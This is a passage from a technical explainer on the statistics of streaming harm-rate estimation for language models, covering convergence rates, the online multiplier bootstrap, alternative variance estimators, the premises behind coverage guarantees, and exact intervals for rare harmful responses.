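If all the constants were 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take 100 million observations at the rate n^(−1/4), one million at n^(−1/3) and 10,000 at n^(−1/2). The three linear rows describe the same algorithm, so the improvement among them comes from sharper proofs.

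### The lower bound, and the better choice of variance

A better proof cannot remove the term n^(γ−1). In the simplest example, the recursion has A_k = 1, a target of zero and normally distributed noise. The averaged estimate is then exactly normal for every n, but its variance differs from the limiting variance by a fraction of order n^(γ−1), so its distribution differs from the limiting one by the same order. In 2025, Butyrin and colleagues took this example from earlier work on gradient descent and used it to settle the best possible rate for γ of at least 2/3. For smaller γ, a gap remained between the upper and lower bounds.

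The 2026 paper by Butyrin and colleagues closes the gap with a lower bound of order n^(γ−1) that holds for every fixed linear model satisfying its conditions. For γ strictly above 1/2 it also gives the leading constant. For the plain proportion with step constant c₀ = 1/2, the formula for this constant works out at 0.242. The convex distance is thus about 0.242n^(γ−1), and the lost coverage follows from the excess variance:

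| Step exponent γ | n | Convex distance | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 0.011 | 94.5% |
| 2/3 | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 94.9% |
| 3/4 | 10,000 | 0.024 | 93.8% |
| 3/4 | 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 94.6% |

The loss of coverage is only about half the distance, because the two normal curves differ most for an interval that extends one standard error on either side. The figures include only the error in the variance, and a rare event also adds an error in shape.

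An interval based on Σ_n avoids this loss. Butyrin and colleagues prove that the convex distance to the normal distribution with covariance Σ_n is of order n^(−1/2) whenever 1/2 ≤ γ < 1. Three sources of error remain, none larger than n^(−1/2). The first is the skewness of W, as in the classical theorem. The second is D, which changes the variance by n^(−γ). The third is the starting guess, which shifts the centre of T by at most a multiple of n^(−1/2). The step exponent no longer affects the rate because Σ_n already includes its main effect, the uneven weighting of the observations.

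This rate is also the best possible in general. Butyrin and colleagues construct a one-dimensional model whose noise is √2 with probability 1/3 and −1/√2 otherwise. Because this noise is skewed and a normal distribution is symmetric, the Kolmogorov distance between the averaged estimate's distribution and a centred normal stays of order n^(−1/2), even when the normal's variance is chosen to fit best.

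Σ_n is also the more convenient of the two to aim for, since the multiplier bootstrap reproduces its uneven weights automatically.

### What curvature adds

In logistic regression, and in stochastic gradient descent more generally, the average correction is not a linear function of the estimate. Sheshukova and colleagues write it as G(θ − θ*) + H(θ), where G is the curvature matrix at the minimum and H(θ) is roughly as large as the squared error of θ. H adds a new term to D with nonzero mean, because errors above and below the target cancel on average but their squares do not.

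The mean squared error at step k is about α_k. Summing these errors over n steps and dividing by √n gives a shift of order n^(1/2−γ) in the centre of T. At γ = 1/2, the best choice for linear problems, the shift would not shrink relative to the standard error. Larger values of γ reduce the shift but increase the variance term n^(γ−1). The two balance at γ = 3/4, where both are of order n^(−1/4). Linear problems with i.i.d. data have no such shift, because the expected error shrinks towards zero by a fixed matrix factor at every step.

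Using Σ_n removes the n^(γ−1) term, so the bound by Sheshukova and colleagues approaches n^(−1/2) as γ approaches 1. It does not remove the shift, so the interval still has the wrong centre, and its width is also slightly wrong. When the step size is constant, combining runs with different step sizes (Richardson–Romberg extrapolation) can cancel most of this bias. Sheshukova and colleagues consider it unclear whether this also works with shrinking steps.

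For γ below 3/4, it remained possible that a better proof would eliminate n^(1/2−γ), as had happened to n^(−γ/2) in the linear case. Belomestny and colleagues ruled this out with a one-dimensional example. Its loss is x²/2 + (x − sin x)/2, with a minimum at zero and a curvature that varies between 0.5 and 1.5. Each noisy gradient is either zero or twice the true gradient, with equal probability, plus or minus 1. With steps of 1/(4(k + 1)^γ), the Kolmogorov distance to the limiting normal distribution is, for large n, at least about

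0.242 × [n^(1/2−γ)/(32(1 − γ)) + n^(γ−1)]

At γ = 3/4 and a million steps this is 0.0086. Halving it takes sixteen times as many steps.

The formula also shows that choosing a schedule by its rate alone can be misleading. At γ = 3/4 the two terms shrink equally fast, but the curvature term is only an eighth of the variance term. At a million steps, a smaller γ therefore balances them better. The expression is lowest near γ = 0.65, at about 0.0046, which is roughly half its value at the rate-optimal γ = 3/4.

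These upper bounds assume strong convexity, so n^(−1/4) is a plausible but not guaranteed rate for the error with Σ_∞ in logistic regression on harm labels.

Belomestny and colleagues also study estimating the limiting variance from the sequence of estimates alone. That variance depends on the curvature of the loss. Once the estimates are close to the target, two losses with slightly different curvatures produce almost the same sequence, so later steps provide less and less information about which curvature is correct. In the worst case, the relative error of any such variance estimate is at least of order n^(−(1−γ)/2). Keeping both this error and the distance to normality below ε takes at least on the order of ε^(−6) steps, compared with ε^(−4) when the variance is known. The result does not apply if the developer also computes the curvature from each response, which is easy in logistic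 regression. It also does not give a lower bound on the coverage error of every interval, since some methods never estimate the limiting variance.

### A simulation that seemed to confirm n^(−1/4)

Alongside their 2024 bound, Samsonov and colleagues simulated temporal-difference learning on a Garnet problem, a randomly generated decision process used for testing. It had 10 states, two actions and three possible successors per state. They drew transitions independently and estimated one value per state, using a step size of 4/k^γ at step k, for γ = 0.5, 0.65 and 0.7. They repeatedly doubled n, the number of averaged estimates, from 1,600 to 1,638,400, and simulated 6,553,600 trajectories. For each n, they measured the Kolmogorov distance between the distribution of the scaled error vector's length and the distribution that length would have under the normal limit.

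The distance was smallest for γ = 0.5. When multiplied by n^(1/4), it appeared to level off, and Samsonov and colleagues concluded that the rate n^(−1/4) "seems to be tight", meaning that a better proof could not improve it.

The 2026 theorem covers temporal-difference learning with independent transitions. Its bound at γ = 1/2 is of order n^(−1/2), so n^(−1/4) is not the true rate for the average of all estimates from the start. The difference should be large over the range of the simulation, because n^(−1/4) shrinks by a factor of 5.7 between the shortest and longest runs, while n^(−1/2) shrinks by a factor of 32.

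However, the 2024 estimator averages only the second half of the estimates, which in the theory makes it equal to 2θ̄_(2n) − θ̄_n. The 2026 theorem gives the distribution of each of these two averages but not their joint distribution, so it doesn't strictly apply to the difference. For the plain proportion, one can calculate the variance of the difference directly, and its relative deviation from its limit is about (2^γ − 3)n^(γ−1)/(2c₀). With γ = 1/2 and c₀ = 1/2, the variance is below the limit by a fraction of about 1.6/√n when only the later estimates are averaged, and above it by about 1/√n when all are. Both deviations are of order n^(−1/2), so discarding the early estimates is unlikely to explain a rate of n^(−1/4).

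Other possible explanations lie in the design of the simulation. Samsonov and colleagues discarded the same 102,400 estimates in every run, which is 64 times n in the shortest run and a sixteenth of n in the longest. For the plain proportion with γ = 1/2, this would put the variance below its limit in the shorter runs and above it in the longest, with a crossing near n = 819,200. The distance would then not follow any single power of n. The step constant was also 4, while the 2024 theorem allows at most 1/2 at this γ.

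Chance could also have affected the measured distances. Samples of this size from two identical distributions would be roughly 0.0004 apart, and a true distance of 1/√n would be only 0.0008 in the longest run. The plots have no error bars, and Samsonov and colleagues note that even these runs were too short to distinguish γ = 0.5 clearly from 0.65. The theorem should take precedence because the simulation is weak evidence about the rate.

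### What a rate is worth without its constant

A rate describes how an error changes with more data. Quadrupling the number of responses halves an error of order n^(−1/2) but reduces one of order n^(−1/4) by only 29%. A rate can also show which effects will dominate in a very long stream. But a developer cannot conclude from the rate alone that a million responses are enough for 94% coverage, because at that sample size the bound C/√n could be 0.001 or 0.5, depending on C.

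The 2026 bounds by Butyrin and colleagues hold for "all sufficiently large n", where both the constant and how large n must be depend on the problem. The explicit conditions in their 2025 theorem show how demanding such a requirement can be. For the plain proportion with c₀ = 1/2, the offset k₀ in the step size must be at least 32^(1/(1−γ)), and n must be larger than k₀. The minimum offset is 32,768 at γ = 2/3 and 1,048,576 at γ = 3/4. In the second case the theorem does not apply to a stream of a million responses, although the recursion may still work well there.

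Two problems with the same convergence rate can also need very different amounts of data. With c₀ = 1/2 and γ = 1/2, the excess variance at a million responses was 0.1% for the plain harm rate. For the harm rate on requests that are not benign, the average correction is only a twentieth as strong, so the same steps give an excess variance of about 20/√n, or 2% at a million responses. Reducing that to 0.1% would take 400 million responses or a larger step constant.

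The 2025 bound also depends on the number of coefficients, d. Under a natural assumption about how the noise grows with d, one term in the bound is of order d²/√n, where n is the number of responses. For 20 coefficients and a million responses, that is 0.4 before multiplying by any constant. The bound applies to joint regions for all 20 coefficients. An interval for a single coefficient involves a much smaller class of sets, and its coverage can be good even when the joint bound is useless.

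All these bounds are for one value of n, fixed in advance. Li, Liang and Zhang (2026) stress in *Weak Convergence Rates for Partial-Sum Processes of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation* that such bounds do not control the largest error along the path, which matters to anyone who watches the estimate as it develops. For the whole path, measured by a different distance, the error is at least of order n^(−(1−γ)/2), even in a one-dimensional model with normal noise. This is the square root of the corresponding term for the final average.

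In practice, simulation is a better way to check whether n is large enough. The developer can generate artificial streams with a known rate, a realistic mix of requests and the planned step sizes, and count how often the interval contains that rate. With 10,000 streams, this measures a coverage near 95% to within about 0.4 percentage points. The result holds only for the rates and request mixes simulated, so the developer should include some that are less favourable than expected.

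## How the multiplier bootstrap builds an interval from a stream

Even when an averaged estimate is almost exactly normal, a developer needs its standard error to build an interval. For regression coefficients, the formula for the standard error contains the unknown matrices Ā and Σ_ε. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, avoids this formula by resampling the data. A statistician draws n observations at random with replacement from the n in the data set, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the recomputed estimates approximates the sampling error of the original one.

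This classical version goes through the whole log a thousand times, so a developer who deletes each response after labelling it cannot use it. But drawing with repeats amounts to giving each observation a random weight, the number of times it is drawn, which has mean 1 and variance very close to 1. Fang, Xu and Yang (2018), in *Online Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Stochastic Gradient Descent Estimator*, instead draw the weight when the observation arrives. Their procedure, the multiplier bootstrap, runs M perturbed copies of the recursion alongside the estimate. Each copy draws a new random weight for each observation and multiplies that observation's correction by it.

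### The algorithm

For linear stochastic approximation, the procedure has seven steps.

1. Fix the step sizes α_k, the number of responses n and the number of replicates M. Start the main estimate and all the replicates at the same value θ_0.
2. When response k arrives, label it and compute A_k and b_k.
3. Update the main estimate: θ_k = θ_(k−1) − α_k(A_kθ_(k−1) − b_k).
4. For each replicate ℓ, draw a fresh weight w_k^ℓ with mean 1 and variance 1, for example 0 or 2 with equal chance, and update θ_k^ℓ = θ_(k−1)^ℓ − α_kw_k^ℓ(A_kθ_(k−1)^ℓ − b_k).
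5. Update the running average of the main estimate and of every replicate, then delete the response.
6. At the end, subtract the averaged main estimate θ̄_n from each averaged replicate. For the coefficient of interest, find the 2.5% quantile q_low and the 97.5% quantile q_high of these M deviations.
7. Report the interval from θ̄_n − q_high to θ̄_n − q_low.

The quantiles swap sides in the last step because the bootstrap uses the deviations in place of the error θ̄_n − θ*. If a replicate rarely exceeds the estimate by more than q_high, the estimate probably doesn't exceed the target by more than q_high either, so the target should be at least θ̄_n − q_high.

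The developer can use the same replicates for other estimates. For a joint region around several coefficients, Samsonov and colleagues measure the length of each replicate's deviation and use the 95% quantile of these lengths as the radius. For the ratio of two rates, the developer computes the ratio in every replicate. In the earlier example, with harm rates of 0.05% by day and 0.175% at night, the ratio is 3.5 and its standard error is about 0.24. The developer could estimate this standard error from the spread of the replicate ratios, without a separate derivation.

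With d coefficients, the developer stores 2d(M + 1) numbers. For 20 coefficients and 1,000 replicates, that is 40,040 numbers, or about 320 kilobytes, regardless of the stream's length. In a regression, each update takes a number of operations proportional to d, so the work per response is proportional to Md. This example requires roughly 80,000 additions and multiplications per response, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run a language model as the judge.

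### Five responses and three replicates

This example uses the same five labels as before (0, 1, 0, 0 and 1), with a starting guess of 0.5 and steps of 1/(2√k). The table shows the main estimate after each response and, for each replicate, the weight followed by the new value.

| k | X_k | Main estimate | Replicate A | Replicate B | Replicate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 → 0.500 | 2 → 0.000 | 0 → 0.500 |
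| 2 | 1 | 0.515 | 2 → 0.854 | 2 → 0.707 | 0 → 0.500 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.366 | 2 → 0.361 | 0 → 0.707 | 2 → 0.211 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.275 | 0 → 0.361 | 2 → 0.354 | 2 → 0.106 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.437 | 2 → 0.647 | 0 → 0.354 | 0 → 0.106 |
| Average with starting guess | | 0.391 | 0.537 | 0.437 | 0.320 |

A weight of 0 skips the response and a weight of 2 doubles the correction. Replicate A happened to double both harmful responses, so its average is 0.146 above the main average. Replicate C skipped both, and its average is 0.070 below. Replicate B doubled one and skipped the other, so its average differs by only 0.046. A thousand replicates would give a distribution of these deviations, but it would not be reliable after only five responses.

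### The same interval as the formula for a plain proportion

For the plain harm rate, a few lines of algebra show what the replicates measure. Rearranging the update for one replicate gives

w_kθ^b_(k−1) = w_kX_k + (θ^b_(k−1) − θ^b_k)/α_k

where the superscript b marks a bootstrap value. When the developer averages over k, the differences on the right mostly cancel, as they did for the main estimate. The left side equals θ^b_(k−1) + (w_k − 1)θ^b_(k−1), and since the replicate stays near p̂, one can put p̂ in the second term. This leaves

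θ̄^b − p̂ ≈ (1/n) × the sum of (w_k − 1)(X_k − p̂)

Each w_k − 1 has mean zero and variance 1, so if the labels are held fixed and only the weights vary, the sum has variance (X_1 − p̂)² + … + (X_n − p̂)², which equals np̂(1 − p̂). Dividing by n² gives p̂(1 − p̂)/n, the same variance as in the standard normal interval.

In the running example, each replicate doubles about half of the 1,000 harmful responses and skips the rest. The number doubled has a standard deviation of √250, or 15.8, so the weighted count has a standard deviation of twice that, 31.6. This equals √1,000, so both methods give 1,000 ± 62. With steps of 1/(2√k), the terms that the approximation drops raise the bootstrap variance by about 0.2% at a million responses. The bootstrap therefore has no advantage over two counters for a developer who wants a plain proportion.

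Weights of 0 and 2 also make the deviations nearly symmetric, since w_k − 1 is then −1 or +1 with equal probability. The replicates therefore do not reproduce the skewness of the true error in a rare-event rate.

### Why reweighting measures the right error

In the general linear case, the real error and the bootstrap deviation follow almost the same recursion:

θ_k − θ* = (I − α_kA_k)(θ_(k−1) − θ*) − α_kε_k

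θ^b_k − θ_k = (I − α_kw_kA_k)(θ^b_(k−1) − θ_(k−1)) − α_k(w_k − 1)(ε_k + A_k(θ_(k−1) − θ*))

The new noise in the second line is the old noise times w_k − 1, plus a term that shrinks as the estimate approaches its target. The weights need mean 1 so that a replicate follows the main estimate on average, and variance 1 so that the noise keeps its size. With a variance of 4, the deviations and the interval would be about twice as large.

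Samsonov and colleagues bounded how far the bootstrap distribution can be from the real one by combining three comparisons. The first uses a Berry–Esseen bound to compare the distribution of the real error with a normal distribution. The second holds the stream fixed and uses a similar bound to compare the distribution of a replicate's deviation with a normal distribution whose covariance comes from that stream. The third directly compares the two normal distributions, which differ only in their covariances.

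For the plain rate, comparing the two normal distributions means comparing p(1 − p) with p̂(1 − p̂). With 1,000 harmful responses, p̂ typically differs from p by about 3%, so the bootstrap's standard error is off by about 1.6%. More replicates can't reduce this error, because they all use the same labels.

The proof can use different normal distributions as the intermediate one. In 2024 Samsonov and colleagues used the limiting covariance Σ_∞ and obtained a rate of n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. In 2025 Butyrin and colleagues used the finite-sample covariance Σ_n and obtained a rate that approaches n^(−1/2) as the step exponent γ approaches 1. The replicates take the same steps as the main estimate and the developer averages them in the same way, so their covariance includes the same uneven weighting of early and late responses. A proof that uses Σ_∞ has to include an error of order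 n^(γ−1) for both the estimate and the replicates, although the two errors nearly cancel.

In their November 2026 paper, Butyrin and colleagues obtain the rate n^(−1/2) for every γ from 1/2 up to but not including 1. Their argument for the covariance starts with the noise in a replicate, w_kε_k. Over random streams and random weights together, this noise has covariance 2Σ_ε, because a weight with mean 1 and variance 1 has an average square of 2. The averaged replicate, scaled by √n, thus has a total covariance of about 2Σ_n. The stream alone accounts for Σ_n of this, since a replicate's average over the weights is the main estimate, so the weights must account for the other Σ_n. This holds on average over streams, but the developer has only one. Butyrin and colleagues therefore show that changing a single observation moves each entry of the bootstrap covariance by at most a constant multiple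 of 1/n, so the covariance for one stream rarely differs from the average by more than a constant multiple of √(log n/n).

### What the theorem guarantees

The coverage result is for a one-sided limit on a single coefficient, or on a fixed linear combination of coefficients. Let q be the 1 − δ quantile of θ̄^b − θ̄_n over all possible weights, with the stream held fixed. If the weights are independent, bounded, and have mean 1 and variance 1, then for all sufficiently large n

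|P(θ* ≥ θ̄_n − q) − (1 − δ)| ≤ C√(log n/n)

The constant C does not depend on n, but it may depend on the data distribution, the step sizes, the number of coefficients and the largest possible weight. Butyrin and colleagues don't give its value. At a million responses, √(log n/n) is 0.0037, so a nominal 95% limit would have coverage between 94.6% and 95.4% if C were 1, and between 91.3% and 98.7% if C were 10. A two-sided interval can miss on either side, so its coverage error could be twice as large.

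The required size of n is also unspecified. For the plain proportion with c₀ = 1/2 and γ = 2/3, the explicit conditions in the 2025 bootstrap theorem require both the offset k₀ in the step sizes and the number of responses in the stream to be about six trillion. The offset is useful in practice because a weight of 2 doubles the step, and an early step that is too long can throw a replicate far off. But the size of the offset comes from the method of proof, and nothing in the algebra for a plain proportion suggests that the bootstrap needs trillions of responses.

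Here q is a quantile of the exact bootstrap distribution, which the developer can only approximate with M replicates. The error is of order M^(−1/2). The bootstrap probability beyond an estimated 2.5% quantile typically differs from 2.5% by about 0.5 percentage points with 1,000 replicates and about 0.16 with 10,000. These errors vary randomly between runs, so their effect on coverage partly averages out.

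The published 2026 version of Sheshukova and colleagues' paper gives rates of up to n^(−1/2) for stochastic gradient descent. For a given γ, the slowest term in the bound is n^(1/2−γ), which comes from the shift that curvature causes in the centre of the distribution. If its constant were 1, this term at a million responses would be 0.032 for γ = 3/4 and 0.004 for γ = 0.9. The theorem also requires strictly positive weights, so it does not cover weights of 0 and 2. A developer could instead use weights of 0.5 with probability 80% and 3 with probability 20%, which also have mean 1 and variance 1.

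The bootstrap may handle this shift better than the bound implies. The shift is proportional to the average squared error of the estimates. A replicate's noise has twice the variance, so its shift should be about twice as large. The gap between replicate and estimate would then be about the same as the gap between estimate and target, and the interval in step 7 would subtract it. A common alternative, the interval between the quantiles of the replicates themselves, would instead move further in the wrong direction. This is a heuristic calculation for the leading term, and Sheshukova and colleagues' theorem does not include it.

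### Getting by with a few replicates

A thousand replicates are practical for 20 coefficients. For 10,000 coefficients, they require storing 20 million numbers and updating all of them at every response. Lam and Wang (2026), in *Cheap Bootstrap for Fast Uncertainty Quantification of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study methods that need far fewer replicates. An earlier version, *Resampling Stochastic Gradient Descent Cheaply for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), describes two such methods. One runs a few recursions in parallel on data resampled with replacement, and the other works online.

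Few replicates can be enough because of a fact about the large-sample limit. The error θ̄_n − θ* and the M deviations θ̄^b − θ̄_n all have the same normal distribution there, and they are independent of each other. Let S² be the average of the squared deviations for one coefficient. The ratio (θ̄_n − θ*)/S then follows Student's t distribution with M degrees of freedom, and the developer can replace 1.96 by the matching t value:

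| Replicates M | Coverage of θ̄_n ± 1.96S | Multiplier needed for 95% | Average width compared with a known standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.5% | 3.18 | 50% wider |
| 5 | 89.3% | 2.57 | 25% wider |
| 10 | 92.2% | 2.23 | 11% wider |
| 20 | 93.6% | 2.09 | 5% wider |
| 100 | 94.7% | 1.98 | 1% wider |

These are theoretical values for the limit, not simulation results. They show that a developer who uses the right multiplier can keep M small without losing coverage, and that the interval hardly gets narrower beyond about 20 replicates.

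Another way to use few replicates is to rank them and build the interval from the smallest and largest of 39 deviations. In the limit, the true error and the 39 deviations are 40 independent draws from one distribution, so the true error is the smallest or largest of them with probability 2/40, and the interval has 95% coverage. It is about 10% wider on average than an interval with a known standard error, whereas the t interval from the same 39 replicates is only about 3% wider. Unlike the t interval, it does not require a normal distribution, as long as the replicates reproduce the shape of the real error.

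### Plug-in, batch means and random scaling

The plug-in method estimates Ā and Σ_ε from running totals and puts them into the formula for Σ_∞. With 20 coefficients, this takes little computation and adds no randomness. With 10,000 coefficients, each symmetric matrix has about 50 million distinct entries, while the bootstrap with 20 replicates stores 420,000 numbers. For temporal-difference learning, Wu and colleagues proved that the plug-in normal distribution approximates the real one at a rate of n^(−1/3), slower than the bootstrap's n^(−1/2), mainly because the plug-in method estimates Σ_∞. The practical difference can be small. For the plain proportion with γ = 1/2, using Σ_∞ put the variance off by only 0.1% at a million responses.

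Batch means require only the sequence of estimates. The developer cuts it into consecutive blocks, averages each block, and infers the standard error from the variation among the block averages. The blocks must be long because successive estimates are correlated. With steps of 1/(2√k) in the recursion for the plain rate, a disturbance near the end of a million responses takes about 2,000 responses to fade. With 50 blocks, the estimated standard error is uncertain by about 10%. The lower bound by Belomestny and colleagues on estimating the variance from the estimates alone applies to batch means for stochastic gradient descent, so better use of the sequence can improve accuracy only up to a limit.

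Random scaling does not try to estimate the variance accurately. It measures how much the running average has wandered:

V = (1/n²) × the sum of s²(θ̄_s − θ̄_n)² over s from 1 to n

The error and the square root of V are both proportional to the unknown standard deviation, so dividing one by the other cancels it. The limiting distribution of the ratio is known and gives the interval θ̄_n ± 6.75√(V/n). The multiplier is large because V averages only a sixth of the variance and varies a lot. On average, the interval is about 30% wider than one with a known standard error. For a single coefficient, however, the method needs only two extra running totals and doesn't require replicates or a choice of block length. But it depends on the whole path of averages, which Li and colleagues showed approaches its limit more slowly than the final average does.

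Samsonov and colleagues noted in 2024 that the guarantees for these kinds of methods were purely asymptotic, with no bound at a particular n. Wu and colleagues have since proved such a bound for a plug-in method. None of the proven rates comes with a useful constant, so the bootstrap's theoretical advantage is weak evidence about which method covers best at a million responses. For practical performance, Samsonov and colleagues refer to earlier experiments, including those of Fang and colleagues.

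For a regression with a few dozen coefficients, the plug-in method is the simplest choice. The bootstrap is more useful when there are thousands of coefficients, or when the quantity of interest is a complicated function of them.

### The premises of the guarantee

All the replicates process the same stream, so a distortion of the whole stream moves the estimate and the replicates together. It adds little or nothing to the replicates' spread, and the interval stays narrow around the wrong number. The guarantee therefore depends on six premises about the data, which cannot be checked from the replicates.

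1. The labels vary enough. The theorems require the noise covariance Σ_ε to be positive definite, and for a plain rate any p strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies this. But the sample size they need grows as p falls. Samsonov and colleagues give an explicit condition for their 2024 theorem. With a million averaged estimates, the variance of a label must be at least about 0.00109, and a harm rate of 0.1% gives only 0.000999. Put differently, the condition asks for about 1,100 harmful responses.
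2. The developer fixes n in advance. The theorem does not cover a developer who looks at the interval every day, or who stops labelling once it is narrow enough.
3. The observations are independent. The weights are independent from one response to the next, so the replicates miss any covariance between labels. If all harmful responses came in clumps of forty from users who retry a jailbreak, the bootstrap variance would be a fortieth of the true one and the interval about six times too narrow. Versions that give a whole block of responses the same weight address this.
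4. Every response comes from the same distribution. Otherwise there is no single θ* for the interval to contain, and a change in the harm rate halfway through shifts every replicate along with the estimate.
5. The labelled responses represent the population. If the developer labels suspicious conversations more often than others and ignores this in the update, θ* is the harm rate among labelled responses, which may be many times the rate among all of them.
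6. The labels are correct. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one, a true rate of 0.1% appears as 0.08%. After a million responses, the 95% interval would run from about 0.074% to 0.086% and exclude the true rate.

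## Why rare harms need counts of events, not counts of responses

For a rare harm, the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the expected number of harmful responses, np. The first premise of the bootstrap guarantee, that the labels vary, never fails outright for a plain rate, but the constants in the bounds grow as the variance p(1 − p) shrinks. This variance is about 0.01 at a rate of 1% and 0.00001 at a rate of 0.001%. At the lower rate, a million responses contain only ten expected harmful ones, which makes them a small sample for the normal approximation.

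### How the error depends on the rate

The ratio ρ/σ³ in the Berry–Esseen theorem shows how the bound depends on p. A label differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. Its third absolute moment is therefore

ρ = p(1 − p)³ + (1 − p)p³ = p(1 − p)[p² + (1 − p)²]

Dividing by σ³, which is p(1 − p) to the power 3/2, gives

ρ/σ³ = [p² + (1 − p)²]/√(p(1 − p))

For small p this is close to 1/√p, and the bound Cρ/(σ³√n) becomes about C/√(np).

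For labels with only two possible values, C is 0.4097. Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev (2018), in *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, credit the proof to Schulz in 2016 and add their own supercomputer check for every n up to 500,000. The best proven constant for all distributions and all n is 0.4690. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, extended 0.4097 to all distributions, but only for sample sizes above roughly e to the power 10¹⁷. With a million labels, the bound is as follows:

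| Harm rate | Expected harmful responses | Berry–Esseen bound | Actual distance, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.130 | 0.083 |

The bound is only about one and a half times the true distance, so the normal approximation is poor in the last row. With ten expected events, the chance of seeing at most ten is 58.3%, but the normal approximation gives 50%.

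The error bound in the 2024 theorem by Samsonov and colleagues grows much faster as p falls. Their proof replaces the third moment, which is about p, with the cube of the largest possible noise, which is about 1 for a rate. The resulting term is 1/(p^1.5 × √n), which is 1/p times larger than 1/√(np). At a harm rate of 0.1% and a million responses, it is 32 instead of 0.03, before multiplying by any constant. The bound is then useless, and reducing the term to 0.03 would take a million times as many responses. The bound is this loose because the proof has to cover every kind of bounded noise, and the estimate itself behaves far better.

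The same theorem's condition on the variance is less severe. For a plain rate, it requires np ≥ 79 ln n, so it depends almost entirely on the number of events. The minimum is about 1,100 harmful responses in a million, and it rises only to about 1,460 in 100 million.

### Ten harmful responses in a million

Suppose the judge finds ten harmful responses among a million. The normal interval is 10 ± 1.96√10, or 3.8 to 16.2 events. The developer can get an exact interval from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. This interval runs from 4.8 to 18.4 events and contains every expected count that gives at least a 2.5% chance of ten or more events and at least a 2.5% chance of ten or fewer. The normal interval leaves out an expected count of 17, although a model with that rate would give ten or fewer harmful responses in about 5% of samples.

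If the expected count is ten, the normal interval contains the true rate in 92.6% of samples. It lies entirely below the true rate in 6.7% of samples and entirely above it in only 0.7%. A developer who relies on it will therefore err mostly by thinking the model safer than it is.

With 1,000 events the problem has almost gone. The normal interval is 938 to 1,062 and the exact one 939 to 1,064.

Coverage does not improve steadily as the expected number of events grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated exact coverage for an event with a rate of 0.5%. The nominal 95% normal interval has 94.5% coverage with 591 observations but 79.2% with 592. When a sample contains one event, the interval reaches up to 1 + 1.96 = 2.96 events. Once the expected count passes 2.96, every sample with exactly one event gives an interval that is too low,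 and about 15% of samples have exactly one event. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same drop occurs near 2,960 responses.

Brown and colleagues found that even in large samples, the normal interval's coverage can be as low as 87.0% when np is at least 5 and 90.5% when it is at least 10, the thresholds at which textbooks often allow this interval. They also object that nobody can check whether np meets a threshold, because p is unknown. Checking the observed count instead doesn't solve this, because coverage is an average over all samples, including those whose count would have led the developer to use a different method. It is simpler to use an interval that works at any count.

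### When no response is harmful

The multiplier bootstrap fails if the stream contains no harmful response and the starting guess is zero. The correction to each replicate is α_kw_k(θ^b_(k−1) − X_k). Both terms in the bracket are zero at the first response, so the replicate stays at zero whatever the weight, and the same happens at every later response. All replicates therefore equal the main estimate, and the interval runs from zero to zero however many replicates there are. A positive starting guess gives the interval some width, but this width comes from the guess, and after a million responses it amounts to a small fraction of one event.

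If each of n independent responses is harmful with probability p, the chance that none is harmful is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance is about 37% when np = 1 and 5% when np = 3. An interval that contains only zero when no harm is observed misses the true positive rate in those cases, so its coverage is at most about 63% when np = 1 and 95% when np = 3.

The second figure is too high. With weights of 0 and 2, a single harmful response appears in each replicate either twice or not at all, so the interval runs from 0 to 2 events and also misses an expected count of 3. Repeating this calculation for each possible count gives a coverage of about 80%, the same as for the normal interval.

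A large log can have this problem once the developer divides it. If the million responses and their 1,000 harmful ones are spread evenly over 200 topics, each topic has five expected events. One or two topics would then have none by chance, and their bootstrap intervals for the harm rate would contain only zero.

### Intervals for small counts

Three well-known intervals avoid the collapse, and a developer can compute all of them from the same two counters, responses and harmful responses.

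The Clopper–Pearson interval applies the exact method of the ten-event example to the binomial distribution. Its coverage is at least 95% for every p and n when the labels are i.i.d. The Wilson interval avoids the collapse because its standard error is not computed at the observed rate. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it because many of the paper's reported rates are close to zero. The Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian, starts from a prior that puts extra weight near 0 and 1 and takes the middle 95% of the updated distribution, with the lower limit set to zero when there are no events.

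The table gives the intervals in events for a large sample, and their coverage at three expected counts:

| Interval | No events | Ten events | Coverage, np = 1 | Coverage, np = 3 | Coverage, np = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 63.2% | 79.7% | 92.6% |
| Wilson | 0 to 3.8 | 5.4 to 18.4 | 92.0% | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 2.5 | 5.1 to 17.7 | 98.1% | 91.7% | 94.4% |
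| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 3.7 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 98.1% | 98.8% | 97.5% |

Statisticians disagree about whether the Clopper–Pearson guarantee justifies the wider interval. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 observations. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, which at the 95% level amounts to adding about two events and two non-events before using the normal formula. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* also prefers Agresti–Coull, but describes the extra width of Clopper–Pearson as modest. With ten events, the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 10% wider than the normal one and 5% wider than Wilson's. That extra width seems a small drawback when the interval supports a claim that a model is safe.

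For rare harms, a reliable confidence interval has to be somewhat wider than the normal interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that several alternatives are shorter on average than the normal interval, except when the true rate p is near 0 or 1. The normal interval is shorter there, but too short to contain p as often as its confidence level requires.

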